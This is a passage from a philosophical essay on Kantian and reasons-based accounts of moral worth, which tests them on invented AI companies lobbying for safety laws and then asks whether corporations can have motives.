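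"Accident" has a special sense here, since the shopkeeper sets his price on purpose. *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident* (Isserow, 2018) gives the example of someone who rescues you because you owe her money. It is no accident that she rescues you, but given her motive, it is an accident that she does the right thing.

The shopkeeper's love of profit makes him honest only by accident of his circumstances. If he took over a kiosk at a railway station, where hardly any customer comes twice and nobody compares prices, the same motive would lead him to overcharge the child. Pomona College course notes on Herman's paper make the same point about the original shop, where he would deal dishonestly if he could get away with it.

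Herman thinks sympathy has the same fault. In her example, a helpful person sees someone struggling with a heavy load outside an art museum and hurries over to help. The stranger turns out to be stealing the art. The desire to help would lead to the same act whether the stranger was an artist or a thief, so it leads to a right act only by luck. On this account, the helper's act lacks moral worth for the same reason the shopkeeper's does.

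The comparison is unfair to the helper because, as the Pomona notes point out, a sympathetic person would usually feel for the thief's victims too. Isserow adds that hardly anyone's desire to help is so indiscriminate. She would gladly help a friend set up a new computer, but that doesn't mean she would help the same friend set off a nuclear bomb. She takes Herman's real worry to be that a desire to help gives no *assurance* against going wrong. That is true, but it is also true of most good motives.

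### Arpaly and Markovits: he had the wrong reason

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, agrees that the shopkeeper's good conduct is in some sense accidental, but she doesn't think the unreliability of the profit motive explains why. She imagines a world where an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right acts. In that world the shopkeeper never overcharges anyone, and we still don't want to praise him for it. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal, and so picks a superb novel for a reason unrelated to what makes it superb.

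In her view, people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar view. Their explanation of the shopkeeper's missing credit goes like this:

1. A right act has moral worth only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. The fixed price is right because it doesn't take advantage of a customer who can't tell a fair price from an unfair one. (Someone with a different moral theory could put another reason here.)
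3. The shopkeeper charges it because a reputation for honesty brings him more money.
4. That it brings him more money is no part of what makes the price right, so his act has no moral worth.

None of these premises involves duty. The shopkeeper would earn credit if he charged the fair price because he didn't want to take advantage of a child, even if he never thought about duty. But he would have to care about the child for her own sake. Isserow notes that defenders of this view usually add that condition, because otherwise a person could earn credit for helping someone in order to look like a hero. If the shopkeeper worries about cheating the child only because her mother would tell the neighbours, he is still acting from self-interest and earns no credit.

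Herman can accept the invisible-hand example, since she never said that profit had to be unreliable. But if profit and fairness always go together, it is hard to say what is accidental about the shopkeeper's good conduct, except that he is pursuing profit and not fairness. That is Arpaly's explanation, and it seems to be the more basic of the two. If so, the railway kiosk example illustrates that his reason was profit all along.

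Arpaly's best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy in the slave-owning South, helps his friend Jim escape slavery. Like everyone around him, he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. His conscience torments him, and he resolves to turn Jim in, but when a perfect opportunity comes, he finds he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak-willed and may as well give up trying to be good.

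Huck does the right thing, but not from duty, because he thinks his duty is to turn Jim in. Whether he deserves praise depends on why he can't go through with it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely soft-hearted, in which case he was a racist boy who did something good by accident. On Arpaly's preferred reading, Huck has spent his days on a raft with Jim, who shares his language, superstitions and ignorance, and has come to see Jim as a person like himself. He even apologises to Jim, which white people in his society would have found unthinkable. If Huck holds back because Jim is a person, he acts for the reason that makes helping Jim right, although he doesn't know it is a moral reason.

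Arpaly also describes a man who acts from duty and deserves no praise. After the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, some Jewish extremists said the murder was horrible mostly because a Jew had killed a Jew. Arpaly imagines Ron, who believes that killing is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. Ron badly wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but holds back because he wants to do the right thing. Sparing her is right, but he gets no credit for it, because her ethnicity isn't what makes killing her wrong. From the cases of Huck and Ron, Arpaly concludes that a desire to do right is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral worth.

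She adds that credit comes in degrees. Someone who keeps helping others through a severe depression cares more about them than someone who helps only when life is going well, and deserves more praise. A person who gives to charity one Sunday morning because the charity happened to call and her credit card was within reach of the bed deserves the least, since she gave for a good reason but doesn't care very much.

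Her account may give moral credit to more agents than she intended. In *In praise of animals* (2023, abstract on PhilArchive), Rhys Borchert and Aliya Dewey argue that views of this kind make some acts of non-human animals praiseworthy. They also warn that a condition strict enough to exclude animals could exclude people who, like Huck, are good without realising it. Still, a reader who is sure that no dog deserves moral praise has some reason to make a thought of duty a requirement for moral credit.

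### Two defences of duty

In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Paulina Sliwa argues that Arpaly and Markovits give credit for acts that are right only by accident. In an example that Isserow retells, Jean drives a friend to an important meeting to spare her great embarrassment. Sparing the friend is what makes the lift right, so on their view Jean should get credit. But suppose the only way to spare her had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend. If all Jean wanted was to spare her friend, it was luck that she only had to drive a car. Sliwa therefore requires that an agent be concerned to do what is right and *know* that her act is right.

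Zoë Johnson King, whose dissertation is titled *Trying to Act Rightly*, also holds that an agent earns moral worth by being moved by rightness itself. A nonmoral example shows the appeal of this view. A small child presses C, E and G on a piano because she likes those three notes. She has played a C major chord, and the notes she likes are what make it one. But she has never heard of chords and wasn't trying to play one, so we wouldn't praise her for her harmony. Perhaps Huck is in the same position, and cares about each thing that makes his act right without aiming to act rightly.

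The comparison helps the defenders of duty only if moral praise is like praise for skill in music. We praise Huck for how he regards Jim, and that is not accidental. In *One Desire Too Many*, Nathan Howard objects more directly that people who defend the desire to do right in this way misunderstand how moral worth is related to the kind of luck in their examples.

Jean's case also depends on assuming that her wish to spare her friend is her only motive. Most people who would drive a friend to a meeting would be horrified at the thought of killing for her. If Jean really would kill, there is something terrible about her character, but it is less clear that she loses the credit for the lift. Isserow cites Markovits's example of a dog-lover who risks her life to save a group of strangers, but who would have saved her dog instead if it had been in danger too. Nobody would deny her praise for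 that reason.

### Whether duty is any safer than sympathy

The case for requiring duty depends on duty being a safer guide than sympathy or profit, which Isserow doubts. She draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's point that someone moved by duty could also help Herman's art thief, if they wrongly believed that their duty to help people outweighs any duty to respect property. In another example, from a student at Pomona, someone gives so much famine aid out of duty that farmers in the receiving country go out of business.

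*Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* points out that Herman's claim is strictly true only if the motive of duty is infallible. It would be infallible if nobody were ever mistaken about their duty, but that is very hard to believe. The paper finds better evidence in Kant for the opposite view, that people can act from duty and still do wrong.

Another Pomona student defended duty as a motive, arguing that someone who badly wants to do the right thing will work hard to find out what it is. The shopkeeper has no such reason to make enquiries, and a sympathetic person may be too busy helping. But the dutiful person may still reach the wrong answer, and then does wrong with a clear conscience.

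Sliwa's knowledge requirement closes this gap, since nobody can know that a wrong act is right. But the requirement is demanding. Isserow imagines John, who sees a child drowning. He is morally required to save her but isn't certain of this, because he thinks he may have duties to himself that the rescue would violate. He is slightly more confident that he must save her, so he jumps in and saves her. On Sliwa's view, he gets no credit for the rescue because he didn't know it was right. Isserow finds this harsh, and most people probably would too.

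Philosophers still disagree about whether moral worth requires knowledge. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, challenges this requirement with cases in which a well-founded belief is true only by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. He thinks acting on such a belief can still have moral worth. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, replies that these cases don't show that knowledge is unnecessary.

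The disagreement matters for AI, where people have to act without knowing very much. An executive who asks for Amodei's waiting period can't be sure that it will do any good. Lifland thinks it far too short, and Sacks thinks that such rules will do harm. If credit required knowing which of them was right, hardly anybody in the dispute could earn it. (She might still know that asking is right *given her evidence*, and if that is all the requirement means, it is much easier to meet.)

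Isserow thinks it is a mistake to make moral credit depend on what someone would have done in other circumstances. Such facts are often good evidence of a person's actual motive. If a woman pulls her poodle from a river but would have left it there without an audience, she probably wanted applause. She gets no credit because she wanted applause, and she would get none even if the river always had an audience. Her credit also doesn't depend on whether she would have jumped in for a Great Dane.

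On Isserow's own account, the agent must care, for its own sake, either about doing right or about what makes the act right. She must also do the right thing competently, which requires justified beliefs about what she is doing. This condition rules out Cara, who wants to do her duty but tosses a coin to decide whether to give to famine relief because she has no idea whether she ought to. John meets the condition because he had slightly better reason to jump in than to stay on the shore. The shopkeeper fails, as he does on every view described here, because he cares about neither honesty nor the child.

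### A company that warns because warnings sell

Whether a company can have motives at all is a separate problem, so suppose that a few directors who agree about everything run Corliss, an AI company that sells its model to banks. The directors have noticed that banks trust a supplier that talks frankly about danger, so they announce that models like theirs can find security holes in banking software. This is true, and the banks fix the holes. The directors made the announcement only to win customers, and they would have published soothing messages if those had sold better.

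On Herman's account, the directors earn no moral credit for publishing the warning. Publishing it was right, but their motive led them to do so only because frightened banks happened to prefer a frank supplier. They also earn none on the view of Arpaly and Markovits, because they acted for the sake of contracts, while the warning was right because it helped people protect their savings. Like the shopkeeper, they did nothing wrong, and the banks got honest service.

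Suppose that auditors become so good at exposing unreported dangers that a company that stays silent always loses its customers. Corliss would then warn the banks every time. This is Arpaly's invisible hand, and a government might reasonably try to build such a market. Bank customers would be much safer, but the directors would deserve no more credit than before.

The directors could have a motive that looks better than this. Suppose they want to prevent a catastrophe because it would wipe out the value of their shares. They then do want people to stay safe, which is what makes the warning right, but only as a means of protecting their shares. If an insurer offered to cover the full value of the shares, the directors would lose interest in preventing the catastrophe. Arpaly and Markovits would still give them no credit, because they don't care about people's safety for its own sake.

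### An executive who never thinks of duty

Marta runs the testing team at another AI company. She reads results showing that the company's newest model gives useful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. She can't stop thinking about the people who might die, and she persuades the company to warn the government and delay the model's release. If anyone asked whether she had done her duty, she would be puzzled, because she never thought of it as a duty.

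Kant would put Marta with his sympathetic helper, who deserves encouragement but not esteem. Herman's argument also counts against her. The same fear could have led her to exaggerate the results to make the government act faster, so it was lucky that the truth was alarming enough. That is a good reason to check frightened people's figures. But a colleague who acted from duty might exaggerate too, if he believed that saving lives mattered more than honesty. If that possibility doesn't reduce his credit for an honest warning, it shouldn't reduce hers.

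Arpaly and Markovits would give Marta credit, because she warned the government for the reason that made warning it right. For Arpaly, how much credit she deserves depends on how much she cares. She deserves a lot if she would have carried on at the cost of her job, but she is close to the Sunday-morning donor if she would have dropped the matter to avoid an awkward meeting. Isserow would also ask whether Marta had good grounds for her fear, and she did, because she had read the results. If she had only watched a frightening film, she would have been right only by luck.

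This seems the best answer, and it applies equally to people who oppose AI regulation. Someone who fights a rule because he fears for the employees of startups it would close can earn moral credit without a theory of duty, as long as he has good grounds for his fear and fighting the rule is in fact right.

Marta's case becomes more like Huck's if we change her opinions. Suppose she believes that a manager's only duty is to the shareholders, and that the warning will cost them money. She feels like a thief but gives the warning anyway because of the people who might die. Her warning has no moral worth on Herman's account, because she can't be acting from duty, but Arpaly could praise her as she praises Huck.

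Paul, who sits on the board, votes for the same warning. He too believes that his only duty is to the shareholders, but he expects the warning to raise the share price. He votes for it because he thinks it is his duty, even though he owns no shares and the delay will cost him his bonus. He does the right thing, but his reason has nothing to do with the people who might die, just as Ron's had nothing to do with Tamara's life. Arpaly would therefore give him no credit for the warning. Sliwa could refuse him credit too, because he reached a true belief about what to do from a false belief about why, and so didn't know that he was right.

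## When duty and profit each favour the same call

Marta, Paul and the directors of Corliss each had a single motive for their warning, but real executives probably have several. Herman remarks in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* that people quite often have more than one motive for an act, each sufficient by itself. Kant, she notes, never explicitly discusses a case in which duty is one of these motives, so his readers have had to work out what he should have said.

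Corliss and four more invented AI companies make their answers easier to compare. Each company's directors again agree about everything, and each company asks for a law that would make developers test, before releasing a new model, whether it can break into banks. In this example, the law is good, and anyone who knows what these directors know has a duty to ask for it. The lobbying costs each company $10 million.

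- Corliss expects the law to earn it $15 million, and its directors ask for it only because of the money.
- Dunmore also expects to earn $15 million. But its directors believe they owe it to the banks' customers to ask, and they would have spent up to $12 million for that reason alone. Either motive would have been enough, and they act on both.
- Ellery expects to earn only $6 million, and its directors would spend up to $6 million for the customers' sake. Neither motive would justify a bill of $10 million, but the two together do.
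- Farrow's directors ask because they owe it to the customers, and they would have asked at a heavy loss. They know that the law will earn them $15 million and are pleased about it, but the money plays no part in their decision.
- Garth's directors ask because the law will earn them $15 million. But they have a firm policy of dropping any plan that turns out to be wrong, and they would have dropped this one.

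Unlike Paul, the directors in these examples who act from duty also care about the customers.

### Battle citations and fitness reports

Henson (1979), in *What Kant might have said*, thought that Kant could have meant two different things by moral worth. One is like a **battle citation**, which honours a soldier for winning a hard fight. Someone earns moral worth in this sense only if duty was the sole motive. The other is like a **fitness report**, which records that a soldier is in good condition whether or not he has to fight. In this sense, the agent can have other motives too, as long as respect for duty was present and would have produced the act alone.

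In *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*, Banham (2011) explains how Henson assigned the two ideas to different books. Henson took the grieving helper in the *Groundwork* to show that nobody acts from duty when an inclination also supports the act. In the later *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant describes duties that people can fulfil only by acting from duty, but he does not object if they also enjoy it. Henson thought the two books were inconsistent because Kant had paid too little attention to overdetermined acts.

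None of the five companies would earn a battle citation, not even Farrow. Its directors would have asked for the law even at a loss, but they didn't have to act against their liking for money, because the law was also profitable. When Sacks denied that Amodei and Altman were being purely altruistic, he in effect refused them a battle citation, but they could agree with him and still hope for a good fitness report.

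Friedrich Schiller mocked the stricter standard in a joke that Simmons (1989) quotes in *Kant on Moral Worth*. A man who enjoys serving his friends worries that he isn't virtuous, and someone advises him to learn to despise them and then help them with aversion. Banham points out that the joke works against Kant only if people are at fault when they do their duty without earning moral worth. On Henson's reading, the *Groundwork* doesn't say that they are. A battle citation honours someone for coping with a situation that nobody should want to be in. Similarly, a firefighter may deserve a medal for going into a burning house, but she does nothing wrong on days without a fire, and she shouldn't start one. Farrow's directors likewise don't need to look for a law that would lose them money.

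Dunmore gets a good fitness report, because its directors would have paid for a $10 million campaign with no prospect of profit. So does Farrow. Ellery doesn't, because its directors would have paid only $6 million out of concern, which would not have covered the bill. Garth also fails, because nobody there would have thought of asking for the law without the prospect of profit. Henson's more generous standard fits what most people would say about a nurse who comes in on her day off after a train crash. She wants the overtime pay but would have come for nothing, and few of us would think less of her for wanting it.

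### Herman's objection to the fitness report

Herman objects that a motive can be strong enough today and too weak tomorrow. Applied to Dunmore, her argument goes like this:

1. Dunmore gets a good fitness report because its directors' sense of duty would have been enough without the money.
2. But it would have been enough only because profit wasn't *opposed* to duty. Suppose that next year the directors have a duty to ask for a second law, which would cost Dunmore $5 million in sales on top of $10 million in lobbying. They would give up at most $12 million for the customers' sake, so they keep quiet.
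3. Their motives haven't changed. They do right this year and wrong next year because profit happens to agree with duty this year.
4. So it is partly an accident that they do right this year, and the standard is too weak.
5. One could instead demand a sense of duty that would win however much money was at stake.
6. But only a thoroughly virtuous person has that. The fitness report has turned into a battle citation for battles that never took place.

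Banham's *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011) explains that Herman rejects the stronger standard because it makes moral worth the same thing as virtue. Virtue is a lasting feature of someone's character, but a person who is not especially good can still do one admirable thing.

Step 4 is open to doubt. Dunmore's directors have two motives, and only their wish for profit agrees with duty by accident. Their concern for the customers favours both this year's law and next year's, because each would protect the customers. Next year the wish for profit will outweigh that concern, and the directors will deserve blame for keeping quiet. But that doesn't make it luck that their concern favours the right law now.

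Herman has to make a similar allowance for her own view. As Simmons notes, Herman accepts that chance can affect how strong someone's moral motive is and what it has to compete with. She replies that chance then affects who is able to act in a morally worthy way, which differs from making a worthy act right by accident. But Henson could say the same of Dunmore. The directors were lucky to face an easy choice this year, and most people who do the right thing have had similar luck.

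### Acting on one motive out of two

Herman's own proposal is that moral worth depends on which motive the agent acts on, not on how strong her motives are. The agent may have other motives, but she must act on duty alone. Farrow's directors like money, but they ask for the law because they owe it to the customers, so they earn credit. They would earn it even if their sense of duty were too weak to outweigh the profit motive on some other occasion. Dunmore's directors earn none, because profit is part of their reason for asking. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, understands Herman to allow that an agent may feel love or affection at the time, as long as duty alone leads her to act.

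A lot therefore depends on the difference between Farrow and Dunmore. Suppose Farrow's directors like money as much as Dunmore's do, and would also have asked for the law if $15 million had been their only reason. Both boards then have a sense of duty and a desire for money, either of which would have been enough. It is hard to say what makes it true that one board acts only on duty and the other acts on both.

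Noa Latham objected, in the summary given by Ferguson (2012) in *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, that we can't make sense of someone who has several motives for an act and yet acts on only one of them. Lewis White Beck had called this idea "an open contradiction" in 1955, in a passage that Isserow quotes. Latham concluded that we have to take the *Groundwork* at face value, so that an act has moral worth only if duty is the agent's sole motive. An executive's decision would then have no moral worth if she also wanted the money, however much she cared about safety.

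Herman's defenders reply that Latham has the wrong picture of how people act. If desires simply cause us to act, it is odd to speak of a desire that favours an act but plays no part in causing it. Kantians think of a desire as an **incentive**, which a person can accept or refuse as a reason for acting, and it becomes her motive only if she accepts it. For example, a teacher marking the exam of a pupil she dislikes fails him because his answers are wrong. Her dislike might have been enough to make a less scrupulous teacher fail him, but it seems natural to say that she didn't act on it.

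Latham could answer that the teacher's dislike of the pupil either affected the mark or wasn't a motive for it. This is correct if a motive is by definition a consideration that moves someone to act. But the teacher still had a *desire* to see the pupil fail, and it had no effect on his mark. In the same way, Farrow's directors can want money without this affecting their vote. Herman's argument requires only that this be possible, although an outsider may be unable to tell such a board from Dunmore's.

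Ferguson argues that the dispute depends on Kant's theory of freedom. On what he calls the "always causal" framework, every motive a person has must help cause the act. If this framework is correct, Herman's view fails, but so does her case against sufficiency. Ferguson also denies that Latham's strict conclusion follows, because he thinks we can judge whether duty determined an act even when other motives were present. If he is right, Dunmore's directors would still deserve credit even if Herman's view failed, as long as duty determined what they did.

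Herman's account would face another problem even if she could answer Latham. Isserow complains that the other motives in the account play no interesting role, and she quotes Michael Weber's remark that Herman makes it safe to have emotions but not to act on them. Someone who visits a sick friend from both duty and affection would earn no credit. This is harder to accept for affection than for profit, since nobody thinks that greed deserves part of the credit. But on Herman's view, the nurse who came in after the train crash also loses all credit if overtime pay was any part of her reason. That is much harsher than giving her no credit for wanting the money, because it also denies her credit for caring about the injured.

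### A good act and a good person

Simmons thinks Henson and Herman both neglect Kant's distinction between the moral worth of an act and that of a person. An act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. Simmons calls this the **genesis model** because the act's worth depends on where the act came from. A person has moral worth on an occasion if she has adopted the right maxim, even if she doesn't act on it. He calls this the **fitness model**, which has a similar name to Henson's fitness report but uses a different standard.

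Simmons's shopkeeper wants both to be honest and to keep her customers, and either motive alone would lead her to charge a fair price. For Henson, that is enough to give her act moral worth. For Simmons, the act's worth depends on the shopkeeper's maxim. If her maxim is "I shall always be honest in my dealings with others", she would still charge a fair price if she cornered the market, and she deserves credit. If it is to be honest except when dishonesty would be more profitable, neither she nor her act has any moral worth, even though her wish to be honest was strong enough in the circumstances to make her charge a fair price.

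He has a good reason for thinking that strength isn't enough. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, Kant says that everyone feels the pull of the moral law and would follow it if nothing pulled the other way. A bad person is someone who follows it only on condition that it doesn't conflict with self-interest. So if moral worth required only a sense of duty that would be enough in the absence of temptation, then everybody would meet the requirement. (Dunmore's directors do better than that, because their sense of duty would have overcome a bill of $10 million.)

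According to Simmons, nobody can adopt a maxim to a greater or lesser degree, so he would object to measuring duty in millions of dollars. On his view, the maxim of Dunmore's directors is to ask for good laws that cost less than $12 million. That is a different maxim from asking for good laws, rather than a weaker commitment to the same one, and it isn't a moral maxim at all. Farrow's directors have no such exception in their maxim, so they and their request both have moral worth.

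Simmons softens this hard standard in two ways. The commitment doesn't have to last, so Farrow's directors deserve credit today even if they become corrupt in five years. This means Simmons isn't simply equating moral worth with virtue. He also allows that the saintliest person might give in under torture or brainwashing. But he makes no allowance for changes in external circumstances, and the threat of bankruptcy is surely one. A board that would ask for a good law at a loss of $500 million, but not if it meant closing the company, would seem to have an exception in its maxim, yet it would be strange to give it no more credit than Corliss.

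The distinction between acts and persons is useful even if one rejects his strict view of maxims. Simmons describes several cases where a good person does nothing that has moral worth. She may lack the power to carry out her intentions, duty may require nothing of her that day, or she may give in to weakness and condemn herself for it. The case most relevant to lobbying involves what Kant calls an imperfect duty, such as helping others, which requires people to act on some occasions but lets them choose which. A generous mother might feed her child out of love but be ready to do it from duty if love failed. Feeding the child then has no moral worth on the genesis model, but this doesn't reduce the mother's own moral worth.

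Supporting safety laws could be an imperfect duty, since nobody expects a company to campaign for all of them. Suppose Farrow's directors, who have campaigned for several laws at a loss, choose their next one because it will make money. They get no credit for that campaign, but they are no worse than before. Simmons considers the suspicion that such people choose to help on occasions when they can profit. The suspicion is justified if their maxim is to help only when they can profit. But people whose commitment doesn't depend on profit may sometimes choose a profitable way to help.

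### Duty as a secondary motive

Most of what people do isn't required by duty, so duty can't be their reason for doing it, but it can still limit what they do. Herman compares duty in this role to a concern for economy. Thrift doesn't make anyone want a coat, but a thrifty person who wants one won't buy an expensive one. Duty is then a **secondary motive**, a commitment that doesn't prompt an act but would stop the person from doing it if it were wrong. Herman calls this a limiting condition.

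She doesn't think this is enough to give a dutiful act moral worth. Some other philosophers do, partly because of an example from Bernard Williams. A man sees his wife and a stranger drowning and can save only one. If he saves his wife only after reminding himself that it is permissible, he has had one thought too many. But if duty can stay in the background, he can jump in because he loves her, and his act can still have moral worth.

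Isserow distinguishes two ways duty might stay in the background. It can act as a *filter*, limiting the agent to what she has judged permissible, or as a *bodyguard*, staying inactive until something seems wrong and then stopping her. Philip Stratton-Lake defends a view close to the filter, and also requires the agent to act for the reasons that make the act right. Paul Benson's view is closer to the bodyguard. He says a moral commitment can give worth to acts that come from nonmoral motives such as sympathy.

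Garth's directors have this kind of commitment, but their other motive is profit. Stratton-Lake would give them no credit, since the $15 million isn't what makes the law right. Benson's examples of nonmoral motives are sympathy and love, but if any nonmoral motive will do, Garth's directors earn credit for making money within moral limits, which is hard to believe. In other cases they would behave better than Corliss's directors, but here both boards ask for the same law for the same money.

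Isserow gives the example of Beth and Don, who have to do a university project together. Beth does all the work, and when they get a high grade, Don assures her that he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. Even if this is true, he had no part in the success. A bodyguard who never wakes up is in the same position. Isserow uses the example to argue against crediting the commitment for acts that come from kindness, but it applies even more clearly to Garth. If Garth's policy works as a filter, the directors did at least check that the law was a good one. But the check only allowed them to act and didn't motivate them, much as a customs officer can clear a lorry full of medicine without having sent it.

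Isserow also argues that people can earn moral worth without such a commitment. Some parents make great sacrifices for a child and never ask whether it is permissible. They might have done the same if it had meant breaking a promise to someone in greater need. As long as the sacrifice is in fact right, it seems harsh to deny them any moral worth. Benson asks for more, because he thinks the commitment must be strong enough to overcome temptation in other situations. In another of Isserow's examples, Don, an extremely selfish man, hears a child crying in a building that is about to collapse. For once he is overcome with concern and runs in to save her. Most people would praise him, but on Benson's view the rescue has no moral worth because Don's commitment to morality is so weak.

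If Isserow is right about the parents and Don, a secondary motive isn't necessary for moral worth. Garth suggests that it isn't sufficient either. A secondary motive could still be a good reason to trust a company, or to admire how its directors usually behave. Marcia Baron defends a view of this sort, on which what matters is how people conduct themselves over a lifetime. Isserow replies that we also want to distinguish Don's rescue of the child from the times he helps people only to advance himself. A view that looks only at his character treats all these acts alike.

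Garth's policy also has a gap. The directors check every plan that somebody proposes, but they can stay silent without anyone proposing it, so their silence is never checked. If the law had earned them nothing, they would have neglected their duty to ask for it without noticing. Baron's version of a secondary motive would close this gap, since she thinks it should also prompt people to reflect on how they live. Directors who did so would ask whether their silence was wrong, and would then ask for the law even if it earned them nothing. But a commitment that can start a campaign does more than rule out wrong plans, and *How Reason Causes Action*, a study of Kantian motivation, objects that Baron is now using the language of a primary motive.

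### The five companies compared

On the reasons-based accounts of Arpaly and Markovits, Dunmore's directors earn credit because they ask for the law partly to protect the banks' customers, which is what makes asking for it right. They earn this credit even though they also want the money. Garth's directors check that the law is permissible, but they don't ask for it to protect anyone, so they earn no credit.

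Ellery is a harder case. *How Reason Causes Action* describes a similar grocer, who believes in fair prices but wouldn't charge them unless it helped him keep his customers. Baron calls this mixture a "hybrid motive". Unlike Corliss's directors, Ellery's would have spent nothing on the law if they hadn't cared about the customers. On a reasons-based account, they should get some credit for acting partly on that concern, though less than Dunmore's directors, who care more.

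| Account | Corliss (profit alone) | Dunmore (either would do) | Ellery (needs both) | Farrow (duty, profit welcome) | Garth (profit within limits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle citation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fitness report | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Herman | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Simmons on the act | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Simmons on the directors | No | No | No | Yes | Only if they would also refuse to stay silent wrongly |
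| Stratton-Lake | No | Only if they check that asking is right | Only if they check that asking is right | Yes | No |
| Benson | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if profit can count as the other motive |
| Reasons-based | No | Yes | Some | Yes | No |

Farrow's directors earn credit on every account except the battle citation, even though they make the same amount of money from the law as Corliss's directors. Showing that a company will profit from a law is therefore not enough to show that it deserves no credit for asking for it. A critic would have to show that the company is like Corliss or Garth, or defend a standard strict enough to deny Dunmore credit.

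The case for excluding Dunmore is weak. Herman's objection depends on what Dunmore's directors would do next year, and Simmons's depends on treating any limit to their commitment as a flaw in their maxim. The reasons-based accounts avoid both problems, and they rightly credit the directors for caring about the customers but not for wanting the money.

### Whether worth comes in degrees

Most entries in the table are a plain yes or no, which can give strange results. Suppose that two companies each expect to earn $6 million from the law. The directors of one would spend $9.9 million for the customers' sake, and the directors of the other $10.1 million. On the fitness-report standard, the second board earns credit and the first doesn't, although they care almost equally. The first board also gets no more credit than Corliss, whose directors wouldn't spend a dollar.

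Arpaly avoids this result because she thinks credit comes in degrees. She describes the question of moral worth as why we praise some people much less than others for the same act. On her view, a board that would spend $9.9 million deserves almost as much credit as one that would spend $10.1 million, and much more than one that would spend $1 million. Simmons could reply that these boards have different maxims, none of them moral. But then a board that would give up millions to protect strangers would still get no more credit than one that would give up nothing.

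If credit does come in degrees, it is tempting to measure it by how much of the total motivation came from concern for others. At Ellery, that would be half, since the directors' concern and the expected profit are each worth $6 million. But suppose the law turns out to be worth $60 million to Ellery. The share now falls to one eleventh, although the directors care about the customers exactly as much as before. They shouldn't lose most of their credit because the law became more profitable. It makes more sense to ask how much they care, provided that their concern is still one of the reasons they act on. (With $60 million at stake, that may no longer be true, since the money would easily be enough.)

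How much effort an act took might also matter. Isserow suggests that the selfish Don may deserve more credit for saving the child than a kinder man would, because it was harder for him. One could also say he deserves less, because he cares less about other people, and she doesn't try to settle the question. The same doubt arises if a sixth company, Hale, asks for the law for the customers' sake and loses $20 million as a result. Hale's directors would earn the battle citation that Farrow's could not. But if Farrow's directors care as much and would have accepted the same loss, it is hard to see why they deserve less credit for their concern. The customers may owe Hale more gratitude, since Hale gave up more for them.

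## Whether a company has motives of the kind that earn credit

The directors of Dunmore, Farrow and the other invented companies agreed about everything, so it was easy to treat each board as one person. In a real company, the chief executive might ask for a safety law because she fears a catastrophe, an investor might back her because he expects a profit, and the lobbyist who drafts the letter to Congress might mainly want to keep his job. When people say that Anthropic wants safety, or that it wants to crush its competitors, they may mean a motive that belongs to the company itself, or they may be using its name as shorthand for some of the people who run it.

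### Reasons that belong to the company

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies have reasons of their own. He held that every company has an "internal decision structure", made up of a chart of who decides what and rules, mostly found in its policies, for recognising a decision as the company's. When managers decide something through the proper channels and in line with policy, French holds that the company itself has acted, and for its own reasons. In his example, three Gulf Oil executives vote on joining a uranium cartel. If one of them votes yes because he has taken a bribe, he must answer for it, but the bribe isn't Gulf Oil's reason for joining. The company's reason comes from its policies.

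If French is right, a lobbyist who supports a safety law because he hopes for a government job doesn't give his company that motive. But good motives become very easy to acquire if a company only has to write them down. Corliss's directors could adopt a policy of protecting bank customers and go on pursuing contracts as before. French's account is plausible only if "policy" means the principles a company actually follows, which may differ from those on its website.

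Christian List and Philip Pettit make a different argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it has beliefs and aims and can act on them. They think a company can be an agent without being just the sum of its members, because adding up the members' opinions often fails to produce a coherent view. Suppose a board has agreed to support a law only if the danger is serious and the law would reduce it. Most members might believe the danger is serious, and most might believe the law would reduce it, yet if only a minority believe both, most will oppose the law.

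| Director | Is the danger serious? | Would the law reduce it? | Support the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict the rule the board agreed on. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all members and questions alike. To stay consistent, the board could vote on the first two questions and let those answers determine the third. The company would then support a law for a reason that only Ana accepts, even though two of its three directors would have opposed the law.

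### Velasquez's objection

Manuel Velasquez took the opposite view in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). He held that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if the agent intended it and carried it out with its own body. A company has no body of its own and acts only through its employees, who move their bodies on their own intentions. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he held that when we attribute intentions to a company, we are only speaking as if it had a mind.

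The voting example is awkward for Velasquez, since most of the directors didn't want the result. But he can reply that each of them intended to follow the procedure, which is enough to explain the result. An auction also produces a price that no bidder chose, and nobody attributes a motive to the auction. So a voting rule can give a company a position without giving it a motive. To have a motive, the company would also have to maintain the position, notice what follows from it, and act on it even when some of its managers would rather not. List and Pettit think that well-organised groups do this, whereas Velasquez would say that the people in them do.

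### Whether a company can care

Even a company with intentions might not earn moral credit. On the reasons-based accounts of Arpaly and Markovits, the shopkeeper earned no credit because he didn't care about the child, and it is hard to picture a company caring about anyone. Amy Sepinwall argues in *Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation* (2017) that companies aren't fit targets for blame because they can't feel emotions.

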